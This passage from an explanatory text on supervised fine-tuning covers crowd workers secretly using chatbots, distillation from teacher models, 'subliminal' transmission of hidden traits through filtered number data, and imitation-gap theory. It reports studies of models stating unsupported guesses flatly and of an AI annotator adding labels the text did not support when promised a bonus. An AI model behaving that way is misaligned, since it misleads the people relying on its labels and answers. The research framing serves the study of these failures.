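A larger study followed in July on Prolific, the platform for research participants. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same kind of task to 168 workers, and the classifier flagged 33.3 percent of their summaries. A classifier's errors can bias such a count in either direction. If it flags a share *f* of all texts, wrongly flags a share α₀ of human texts and misses a share α₁ of AI texts, the true share of AI texts is

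$$\pi = \frac{f - \alpha_0}{1 - \alpha_0 - \alpha_1}$$

With this correction, the estimate was 35.4 percent. A classifier that never flagged human writing and missed 6 percent of AI texts would give the same number. The researchers estimated the error rates on the classifier's training data, so the correction assumes that the classifier makes errors just as often on the workers' summaries. That may not be true, for example if workers edited the chatbot's output.

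The researchers then randomly assigned 720 other workers to nine versions of the task, to see what would discourage them from using AI. Without any restriction, the estimated share was 27.6 percent. Asking workers to write "in your own words" made no clear difference. Telling them not to use ChatGPT, and that the researchers would be monitoring this, lowered the share to 24.0 percent. When the researchers also showed the abstract as an image, so that workers couldn't copy it, the share fell to 15.9 percent. Disabling copy and paste worked equally well.

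Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is a poor substitute for detecting it. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, because they had finished impossibly fast or had pasted text with line breaks typical of ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted it, even though the researchers had promised in the survey to pay them either way.

### Contractors for AI companies

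In September 2026, contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues were dismissed "all the time" for using AI. One contractor who had used AI shared an apparent termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit completing projects with language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

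An internal document told reviewers checking for AI use not to rely on GPTZero or any other detector, because such tools "are not reliable". It told them to judge the overall pattern instead, and not to tell contractors what had made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

This policy is sensible even though the classifier in the crowd-work studies did well. Researchers built that classifier for one task and mainly for OpenAI's models, and used it to estimate a total, where a few errors hardly matter. A company that dismisses people has to be right about each person. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human answers, a contractor who submits 100 honest answers has a 63 percent chance of at least one false accusation. Reviewers who look for overused dashes and repeated words will make mistakes too, but Cox's report gives no error rate for them.

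Much of the work Cox describes was rating and criticizing ChatGPT's answers, not writing demonstrations. When workers secretly have a chatbot do the rating, this affects the reward used in RL but not the text that SFT imitates. Neither Cox nor the two crowd-work studies measure what share of the AI companies' demonstration data came from AI. The 2023 estimates are a poor guide to that share, since they concern a tedious task that chatbots do well, and both chatbots and the penalties for using them have changed since then.

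### What changes when the demonstrator is a model

When a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, the causal diagram of SFT stays almost the same. The teacher's parameters replace the labeler's knowledge, and whatever the teacher's developers rewarded replaces the labeler's pay. The answers are still finished before the student makes any predictions, so training still doesn't reward the student for influencing the teacher. The exception is a loop in which the teacher is an earlier version of the student. If contractors paste ChatGPT's answers into the data for the next ChatGPT, the deployed model's answers affect its successor's training, as in performative prediction.

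The student also inherits the effects of the teacher's rewards without ever receiving them. Suppose RL has trained the teacher to the optimum of the objective that Zeng and colleagues give, with reward *r*, reference model *p*_ref and constant β. The odds it gives to answer *a* over answer *b* are then

$$\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(b \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

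This has the same form as the labeler's choice between a plain and a hedged sentence, with the reward in place of her pay and β in place of τ. Suppose the reference model wrote both sentences equally often and the reward model scored the plain one a point higher. A teacher trained with β at 0.5 would then write the plain sentence as often as the labeler did, and so would a student that imitated the teacher perfectly. The student's developer may not know that such a reward existed, because companies that sell access to a model rarely publish how they trained it.

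Teachers' answers also resemble one another more than people's do. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, the average overlap in wording between summaries of the same abstract was 45.6 percent for those classed as AI-written and 27.1 percent for the others. This matters for SFT because a teacher's mistake can appear in the data many times. Suppose 100 labelers answer the painter question. If 70 look him up and split 70/30, 49 write Ghent and 21 write Bruges. If the other 30 use the same chatbot and its answer is always Bruges, Bruges leads by 51 to 49.

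### Copying a stronger model

In early 2023, many researchers hoped to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Some of these models seemed nearly as good as the original. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, most of it from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

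About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Adding more of the same data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

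One of their examples shows how both results can be true. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and most of it was correct. The student's answer had the same three parts and authoritative tone, but was completely wrong. A rater without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors. Crowd workers judged the students much as reviewers judge paid labelers, and style was the easiest thing to judge.

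Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap to pre-training, from which ChatGPT had learned far more than the open models had. The imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a pre-training dataset. A student model can learn how ChatGPT lays out an answer from a few hundred words, because the layout is much the same on every subject, but it has to learn each fact separately.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, modeled on those in an existing test. Student models trained on these improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The study is therefore evidence that a modest amount of data isn't enough to copy a much stronger model's general ability. It doesn't show that AI demonstrations are bad in themselves. Its base models are also very weak by current standards.

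### Traits passed through unrelated data

A student might also pick up traits that its demonstrations never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and investigates it. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest with ordinary SFT. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favorite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

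The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student has to adjust its parameters to match, and some of the adjustments that produce the right numbers also make it favor cats. A short calculation shows why this might happen when teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the teacher's parameters are the student's, θ₀, plus a small change εΔ. At θ₀, the gradient of log *p* averages to zero over the student's own answers. The teacher gives each answer more often than the student does by a factor of about 1 + εΔ·∇log *p*. If *g* is the average direction in which SFT on the teacher's unfiltered answers pushes the student, then

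$$\Delta \cdot g \approx \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\left[\left(\Delta \cdot \nabla \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\right)^2\right] \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the change that made the teacher different, whatever the prompts are about. This isn't guaranteed if the teacher and student have different base models, because the same change in parameters could have a different effect in each network. Traits should therefore pass this way mainly between models that share a base model. The calculation doesn't show how large the effect is. If the teacher was given an instruction instead of being trained, the calculation applies only if a small change in parameters would have had about the same effect as the instruction.

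Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how developers fine-tune the student. LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little compute, leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A setting called the rank determines how complex the correction can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but was only 22.0 percent at rank 256.

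Even the 50.4 percent figure depended on the prompt. The researchers had trained that student with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. When they removed the instruction before asking about animals, only 12.9 percent of answers mentioned wolves. In the cases they examined, switching off the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" also removed most of the effect. The student had apparently tied the preference to that word, which appeared in every training example.

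Subliminal learning therefore seems to be a minor risk for a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, at least for simple preferences like these. The original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but its cause there is less clear because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments do show that removing every visible mention of a trait doesn't always keep a student from acquiring it.

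### An AI annotator offered a bonus

A human labeler responds to the rule that sets her pay, and an AI demonstrator may do the same if its prompt mentions such a rule. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with three commercial models that labeled short texts about ordinary people, some of whom shared a name with one of 995 celebrities. The models were to use only information stated or clearly implied in the text, and otherwise answer that they could not determine the label.

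One text mentioned only that a woman called Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment, using information about the singer that was not in the text. When the text gave no clue, the model filled in the celebrity's occupation for 17.0 percent of the famous names and never did so for invented names. The gap between famous and invented names rose to 29.3 percentage points when the prompt promised a bonus for every specific label, and to 25.7 points when it warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. Both increases also appeared in a set of 695 celebrities that the researchers had held back to confirm their results.

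The warning had this effect even though it called for accuracy, probably because the model's guesses were nearly always true of the celebrity. Of the specific labels it gave under the bonus, 97.5 percent matched the celebrity's real details. A company that checked these labels against an encyclopedia would have found almost no errors, although the text supported none of them.

No one paid GPT-5.6 Luna, and the result doesn't show that it wanted a bonus. The sentence also indicated what kind of label the requester preferred, so the model may have treated it as an instruction. Telling the model that every annotator would get the bonus whatever labels they chose would help separate these explanations, but Wang and Song didn't try this. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost never filled in a celebrity's details under any of the instructions. On a separate question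 about the person's gender, the bonus for specific labels made Claude decline to answer more often, 92.9 percent of the time instead of 86.3 percent.

The researchers collected labels but didn't train a student model on them. If a developer did, and left the bonus out of the student's prompts, the student would learn to give the additional labels without being offered a bonus. If the student's earlier training hadn't covered the singer, it would have no information connecting a text about walks and vegetables to the label "entertainment".

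### Why a developer might still prefer AI demonstrations

AI demonstrations can be better than those written by hurried people. In the Prolific study, the summaries classed as AI-written kept 40.1 percent of the key terms in the original abstracts, compared with 31.2 percent for the human ones. Asking workers directly not to use AI slightly lowered this share even in the human summaries. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating, since its importance depends on why someone is collecting the text. A researcher studying how people summarize needs human summaries, but a developer may not need them to train a model to summarize well.

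The similarity of a teacher's answers can also help, because a student can learn a consistent format from fewer examples than it would need if every labeler used a different one. Developers can have a model rewrite answers to suit what the student already knows, which would take people much longer.

The main advantage of an AI demonstrator may be that a developer can rerun it under different conditions. A model can label a text with the name visible and again with it hidden, whereas a human labeler can't forget what she read in the catalogue. Wang and Song did this and used the label made with the name hidden whenever the two differed, which raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 96.5 to 99.9 percent. Hiding the names, or adding a one-sentence reminder that the person might merely share a celebrity's name, eliminated occupation, age and country labels that the text didn't support. The reminder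 also made the model worse at labeling gender, even when the text stated it. Still, finding and fixing a comparable bias in a human workforce would take new instructions, new training and probably a new pay rule.

These checks require the developer to know which model wrote an answer and what prompt the model was given. If a labeler secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer knows neither, and may have paid an expert's rate for it.

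## What does an imitator do when the demonstrator knew more?

A labeler using a museum catalogue can answer from text that the student model never receives, and so can a chatbot using a search tool. SFT still trains the student to predict their answers, and the best the student can do is average its predictions over everything they might have known.

Let *h* be the hidden information, such as the birthplace the labeler read in her catalogue. The lowest possible loss belongs to a model that gives each answer the probability

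$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, h)$$

Here *P*(*h* | *x*) is the probability of the hidden information *h* given the prompt and the model's own knowledge, and *q*(*y* | *x*, *h*) is the probability that a demonstrator who knew *h* would write *y*. A perfect imitator's answers have the same distribution as if it guessed *h* by drawing one value at random from *P*(*h* | *x*), then wrote what a demonstrator who had observed that value would write. A network need not go through these two steps to produce that distribution.

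Suppose someone asks the finished model about a painter who doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. From his surname and his teachers, the model gives Ghent a probability of 50 percent, Bruges 30 percent and Antwerp 20 percent, and these numbers are right on average for painters like him. The labelers looked up every painter they were asked about and always found the correct city. Whatever the city, they stated it flatly 98 percent of the time and added "probably" the other 2 percent. The best imitator then answers as follows:

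| City | Model's belief | "He was born in ..." | "He was probably born in ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent | 50% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| Bruges | 30% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Antwerp | 20% | 19.6% | 0.4% |

Like the labelers, the clone gives a flat answer 98 percent of the time. The labelers' flat answers were all correct, but the clone's are correct only when its random draw matches the truth, which has a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent.

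This problem doesn't show up in the log loss, which averages 1.13 nats (1.03 from the city and 0.10 from the tone), the lowest average possible for a model with the same information. A model that wrote "probably" 98 percent of the time would describe its own beliefs much more honestly, but its loss on the tone would be 3.83 nats instead of 0.10.

Developers can also make the model name its most likely city every time instead of drawing one at random. It then always says Ghent and is right 50 percent of the time. This improves accuracy, but the tone stays as flat as before.

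A larger dataset wouldn't help, because the clone already predicts the labelers as well as its information allows. Putting the catalogue entry in the prompt would help, since the birthplace would no longer be hidden. But developers would have to do this for everything the labelers knew, and they couldn't tell from the model's answers if they had forgotten something. The loss on the city will be high, but it would be just as high if the labelers had disagreed with one another.

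The same averaging applies to asking questions. Suppose an airline records its support staff answering messages such as "Please move my flight to Tuesday." The staff can see each customer's bookings, so they ask "Which flight?" only in the 2 percent of cases where a customer has more than one. A clone that can't see the bookings should ask nearly every time, but it learns to ask in only 2 percent of cases and makes up a booking number in the rest.

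### Calibrated as a predictor, miscalibrated as a speaker

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The painter clone is perfectly calibrated about what labelers write. It gives "He was born in Ghent" a probability of 49 percent, and labelers would write that sentence for 49 percent of such painters. But the confidence it conveys about the painters themselves is badly miscalibrated. A reader of "He was born in Bruges" will assume the writer is nearly certain, yet flat sentences like this one are wrong 62 percent of the time.

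Both descriptions are true because the clone's uncertainty is in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and the reader sees only one sentence. Someone who asked the same question in ten separate conversations would almost certainly get more than one city, and could infer that the clone was guessing.

There is good evidence that base models are calibrated in the predictor's sense. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures how often a model's sampled answers to a question share the same meaning, and finds that in base models this frequency closely matches how often the answer is correct. It attributes this to the models' nearly minimal loss. If a model's probabilities were off in some simple, consistent way, correcting them would lower the loss, so training tends to remove such errors. The tests cover only four datasets, all with open-ended answers.

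Current models do much worse as speakers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares a model's intrinsic uncertainty with the decisiveness of its wording. Researchers measure intrinsic uncertainty by how often repeated samples contradict each other. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a statement from its wording alone. A model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence, as the painter clone would if it stated every fact in the same flat tone. State-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. We would expect such scores if these models had learned their tone from well-informed writers, but the scores don't show that they did, because the models have also been through RL and other training.

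### Treating a guess as evidence

In an answer of several sentences, the clone's input soon includes its own earlier sentences, not a labeler's as in teacher forcing.

Suppose the clone draws Bruges. In the training data, the words "He was born in Bruges" were strong evidence that the painter was born there. Even if labelers had been right only 90 percent of the time, with their errors split evenly between the other two cities, reading that sentence should raise the probability of Bruges from 30 to 89 percent. The sentence is no evidence when the clone wrote it, because the clone drew the city at random. But the network calculates its next word from the same text in either case, so it is likely to go on to name a Bruges workshop and guild, as someone who had just read about the painter in a catalogue might.

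In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate what they call self-delusion with a choice between two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings leave out what she knew beforehand, so the model opens each box with probability one half. Once it has chosen a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box held the prize in every recording. The correct probability is still one half.

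The remedy in theory is to distinguish between conditioning on an action and intervening. Conditioning treats the action *a* as something the expert did, and so as a clue to what she knew. Intervening, written do(*a*), treats it as something that came about without that knowledge. If *o* is what the model observes after acting, the two give different beliefs about the hidden fact:

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(h)\, P(a \mid h)\, P(o \mid h, a)$$

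$$P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(h)\, P(o \mid h, a)$$

The two calculations differ only in the factor *P*(*a* | *h*), the probability that an expert who knew *h* would choose *a*. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action. If the model chose it without knowing *h*, the choice is no evidence about *h*, and the model can learn about *h* only from what happens next.

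Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed gambling machine to show how much this factor matters. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This result is three times as likely if arm 1 is best as if arm 3 is, so the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 should fall to a third. But an imitator that conditions on its own pull also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were best. So a failure on arm 3 doubles the odds that it is the best arm.

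In one 20-round run, the conditioning imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. It settled on arm 2 in another run and happened to settle on the best arm in another. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions tried several arms in each of its three runs and ended up mostly on arm 1.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that the distinction makes little difference when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as when the user has pasted in the catalogue entry. It matters most when the user's messages are vague and the model cannot find out more.

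*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tests whether real models distinguish their own text from text by others. A base model's predictions were about equally uncertain after its own text and after text by other models, which fits the theory, since a base model has only learned to continue what someone else wrote. Models with further training made less uncertain predictions after their own text. The theory calls for the opposite, because a model that gave its own guesses no weight as evidence should be less sure after them than after an expert's statements. But these models may just find their own style easy to predict, so the result doesn't show what they infer about facts.

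### When missing information does harm

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the averaging formula for any student that observes less than its teacher, and calls the resulting difference in behavior the imitation gap. One of its examples has four doors. The first needs a code and leads to a reward of 1. The other three open freely, but one leads to a reward of 2 and two lead to a penalty of 2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door leads to the 2 and goes straight to it. A clone that doesn't know opens one of the three free doors at random, for an average of −0.67. It would do better to learn the code and always take the 1, but the teacher never did this, so no demonstration shows it. Likewise, if every labeler looked up every answer, no demonstration would include "I don't know," even where the model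 would do better to say it.

Weihs and colleagues add that RL may not fix the clone afterwards. The clone would first have to unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find the right code by chance, which is nearly impossible if the code is long. An agent that starts without imitation at least has less to unlearn.

Not all hidden information does this kind of damage. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for when an imitator can match an expert's results despite seeing less. Their example uses drone videos of highway traffic, which show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers use to decide when to accelerate. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the drivers always make the right choice and score 1, while a clone that makes each choice exactly as often as they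 do at a given position and speed scores 0.5.

The harm arises because the tail light affects both the driver's choice and whether that choice was right. If it affected only her choice, the clone could average over it without doing worse. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a test on the causal graph. They remove the arrows that leave the action, and imitation is guaranteed to work if and only if some set of variables that the imitator observes then blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to a series of decisions.

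In SFT, the test separates the labeler's habits of wording from what she knows. If she prefers "was born in" to "came from" because of where she grew up, that doesn't affect whether her answer is true, so a clone can harmlessly reproduce her mix of phrases. What she read in the catalogue affects both her answer and whether it is correct. No variable the model observes breaks that connection unless the model's own knowledge already includes the birthplace.

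Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, draw a similar rule from robotics: a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. In the driving experiment *Learning by Cheating*, a program that knew the exact position of everything on the road taught one that had only a camera. This worked because the camera image contained roughly what the teacher knew. Robert and Qader note that researchers who train language models this way have largely rediscovered the problem without using the earlier results.

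### What interaction can repair

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) identifies when an imitator can eventually match a better-informed demonstrator. The imitator's observations must eventually reveal what the demonstrator knew, and its early mistakes must be recoverable. Under these conditions, methods that train the imitator on situations its own actions created succeed, but plain behavior cloning may still fail.

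They tested this on another five-armed machine, where a signal after each pull indicates whether the imitator chose the correct arm, but is sometimes false. When the signal is false exactly half the time, it carries no information and no method works. At every other setting they tried, an imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert after 2,000 pulls. An imitator that conditioned on its pulls succeeded at some settings but failed completely at nearby ones, where it kept repeating its first random choice and was right only a fifth of the time. It did better with an error-prone expert, because that expert's choices are weaker evidence and the signal could outweigh them.

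Their general result bounds the average gap in reward between expert and imitator over a very long task. For an imitator trained on the situations its own actions lead to, the gap is at most the error that remains late in the task, multiplied by a constant that measures how much reward the expert loses in recovering from a mistake. For behavior cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at every step, including the first ones, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap is about that large for some tasks. A behavior-cloned imitator can therefore predict the later parts of the expert's recordings perfectly and still lose reward until the end of the task because of its first guess.

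A milder version appeared in simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving a behavior clone a memory of its last five steps should have helped it infer the target, but it performed worse. An imitator trained on the expert's advice about its own runs did not show the same sharp decline.

Ortega and colleagues describe how such training can produce the right beliefs, using a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model takes an action, the expert then reveals what she would have done, and the model is scored on the probability it gave to her choice. Its own action stays in the record, so it learns what experts do after an action that no expert chose. The paper proves that the resulting model treats its past actions as interventions. The method requires the expert to be available during training. SFT uses a finished dataset, where a recording stops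 being usable as soon as the model's choice differs from the expert's. Switching to another recording doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence has this problem.

Counterfactual teaching would fix only part of the problem with the painter question. Suppose the model writes "He was born in Bruges", and a labeler who has looked him up adds the sentence she would write next. For half of these painters she will correct the city to Ghent, and for a fifth of them to Antwerp. A model trained on her additions would no longer treat its own first sentence as evidence of where the painter was born. But it would still write that sentence without hedging and be wrong just as often, because it would still be predicting someone who had looked the painter up. Nothing in the conversation reveals the birthplace, so the model can't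 learn what the labeler knows, however long the conversation continues.

With a search tool, the model could find the birthplace, but it would still have to learn to use the tool. Weihs and colleagues show the difficulty with a corridor that has a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and always points toward it. The student starts in the middle and sees only the neighboring squares. From the middle squares, the teacher points left as often as right, so the student learns to wander at random until it can see an end. If each end is ten squares away, the student needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if necessary would take 19 on average, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it already knows where the goal is.

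Their remedy is to imitate the teacher only where the student can reproduce its choices, and use RL everywhere else. *RAIL* (2026) instead trains the teacher to act only on information the student can also recover. The nearest equivalent for SFT would be to have labelers answer without a catalogue, but they would still remember things the model hasn't learned.

### The same data, less computing power

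The demonstrator can have an advantage even when the prompt contains everything she used. Suppose an accountant multiplies two-digit numbers in her head and uses a calculator only when a number has three digits. A model trained to imitate her learns not to use the calculator for 37 × 46. The prompt determines the answer, 1,702, but the model can't reliably work it out without the calculator, so it spreads its probability over several plausible numbers.

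As with the painter, the clone states an answer that it has in effect guessed, because it has learned from the accountant not to use the calculator for two-digit numbers. If the accountant were worse at arithmetic than the model, the clone would use the calculator too often. A more capable model could fix this problem by learning to multiply from the data it has, but it still couldn't work out what the catalogue said in the painter's case, however much computing power it had.

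*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case, in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted 100 difficult mathematics problems with and without a correct solution to consult. Without one, it got 30 percent right and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" about 183 times per answer. With the full solution, it got 98 percent right and used such words 9 times per answer.

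They then fine-tuned copies of the model on either 800 correct answers written without help or 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. The original model scored 54.8 percent on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Training on the unaided answers lowered the score to 51.0 percent, while training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2 percent. The models in the second group had apparently learned to skip expressing doubt and checking their work, which they still needed to do.

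The assisted answers were also about six times shorter, so the damage could have come from learning to stop early. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalized words that express uncertainty during RL. This also lowered accuracy, though less than training with a solution-reading teacher did. But the penalty shortened the answers too, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length.

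Knowing the answer was also not enough to remove the doubt. When Kim and colleagues showed the model only the final written solution, without the long reasoning behind it, accuracy rose to 78 percent but the number of uncertain words fell only to 160. Most of the change in style therefore seems to have come from seeing the full reasoning. The harm also depends on the task. In chemistry, where the training questions came in six main types and the test questions were similar, models taught by a copy of themselves that could read the solution became both briefer and more accurate.

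Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, give another reason for caution. They also used a copy of the student as the teacher and gave it a solution to read, but in one version the solution was to a different problem. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 28 to 56 percent on AIME 2024 when the teacher had the irrelevant solution, and to 45 percent when it had the right one. They studied gains in models that had not been reasoning at length, so their result doesn't contradict the losses that Kim and colleagues found. But it shows that a solution in the teacher's prompt changes how the teacher writes even when the solution is irrelevant to the problem. To measure the effect of the hidden answer alone, researchers would need to compare a teacher that has read the right solution with one that has read an irrelevant one.

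## Why would training on unknown answers teach a model to fabricate?

A model trained to imitate a labeler can't see the catalogue she consulted, so it has to guess what she read there. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training on such answers makes guessing a habit that the model carries over to questions no labeler answered. He made the argument in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, which Local News Matters dates to April 19, 2023. Researchers still treat it as one of the main explanations of why SFT might make a model less truthful.

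### Schulman's argument

Schulman pictured the base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from pre-training, some stored more firmly than others. According to The Decoder's report of the talk, he described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. On this view, demonstrations add few facts and mainly teach the model a rule for outputting facts it already has.

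Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains this fact, the model learns to answer from the graph. Now suppose the data also include a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", but the pre-training data never mentioned the film. The answer is correct, but the graph doesn't contain it. The rule that fits this example is to produce a title whether or not the graph contains one.

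Labelers can't prevent this because they can't see what the model knows. Suppose they answer 80 of 100 questions and write "I don't know" for the other 20. A small model knows 50 of the 80 answers and none of the 20, so 30 examples teach it to answer without knowledge. A large model knows all 80 and also 10 of the 20, so no example teaches it to guess, but 10 teach it to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer. No single set of answers would suit both models, because they know different things.

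*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) gives a more detailed version of the argument. It applies only to questions that the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge, not to tasks like summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg argues that when the model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, it may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it may generalize and learn to make things up.

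Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds" and that developers therefore must use RL for such questions. This is too strong, because he shows that generalizing from unknown answers would be harmful, but not how much a real network generalizes from them rather than memorizing them.

### What log loss can reward

Researchers often restate the argument in terms of reward. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the view that SFT "rewards producing an answer on every training example". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) warns that when the recorded answers go beyond what the base model knows, SFT "rewards valid-looking answers under uncertainty".

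Log loss contains no reward for answering or for sounding confident, so training can't literally reward either. If the labeler had written "I don't know", training would have made that response more probable just as readily. Log loss even penalizes overconfidence in the model's predictions, as the labelers' 70/30 split between Ghent and Bruges showed. Training "rewards" answering without hedging only in the sense that doing so raises the training score when the labelers answered that way.

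The labeler's sentence about the painter shows what the model might learn from this. Leaving aside the full stop, its loss has two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{He was born in} \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(\text{Ghent} \mid x, \text{He was born in})$$

With the probabilities used earlier, the left-hand part is 0.42 nats and the right-hand part is 3.91. Lowering the right-hand part teaches the model a fact about one painter, while lowering the left-hand part teaches it to answer this kind of question with a flat statement, since the opening words already rule out "I don't know" and "He was probably".

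The habit accounts for much less of the loss on this example, but it applies to many more examples. In a dataset of 10,000 such questions about different painters, the flat opening appears 10,000 times, while each birthplace appears once. So we should expect a model to learn the habit first, and Kaplan and colleagues found that their models learned the question-and-answer format before they learned new facts.

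Separating the two lessons also helps answer an objection that a reader posted below Goldberg's essay. The reader argued that fine-tuning all of a network's parameters also updates its knowledge, much as pre-training does, so the model could simply learn that the film is called *Solo*. It may well learn that fact, but the example also teaches it to supply a title when someone asks for one, and the next question may be about a film that is in neither dataset.

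Style alone doesn't explain why unknown answers would do more harm than known ones. "Sci-Fi" is as flat an answer as "Solo", so the Star Wars example teaches the same style.

### A signal of not knowing

To fill this gap, the argument needs something inside the network that differs between the two cases, such as a signal that is on when the network can recall an answer and off when it can't. Suppose one model answers flatly 95 percent of the time when the signal is on but only 50 percent when it is off, while another ignores the signal and answers flatly 95 percent of the time either way.

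If every training question is about a known fact, both models have the same average loss on the choice to answer flatly, 0.05 nats. Training favors neither, so the cautious model can stay cautious. If half of the questions are about unknown facts, the cautious model's average loss rises to 0.37 nats while the other's stays at 0.05, so training pushes the model to ignore the signal. If labelers could somehow write "I don't know" for exactly the questions where the signal is off, training would instead push the model to use the signal to decide whether to answer.

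The argument therefore assumes that the base model has a usable signal of what it doesn't know, and that its choice between answering and abstaining depends at least partly on that signal, or could. Without such a signal, there would be no link between it and abstaining for training on unknown examples to break, and removing those examples would not help the model recognize when to abstain.

The best evidence for such a signal comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used sparse autoencoders on a base model to find directions in its internal activity that indicate whether it recognizes, for example, an athlete or a film. Adjusting the activity along these directions could make the fine-tuned chat model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Since the directions came from the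 base model, fine-tuning had apparently reused an existing signal. But this finding only partly supports the argument, because a model may recognize a painter's name and still not know where he was born.

Other researchers look for the signal with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that read only the first step of a model's reasoning scored 0.787 at predicting whether the final answer would be correct. This means it would rank a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 79 percent of the time. The model still continued with the failed attempts, so models don't always act on a signal that researchers can read. The paper calls the signal diagnostic, not causal.

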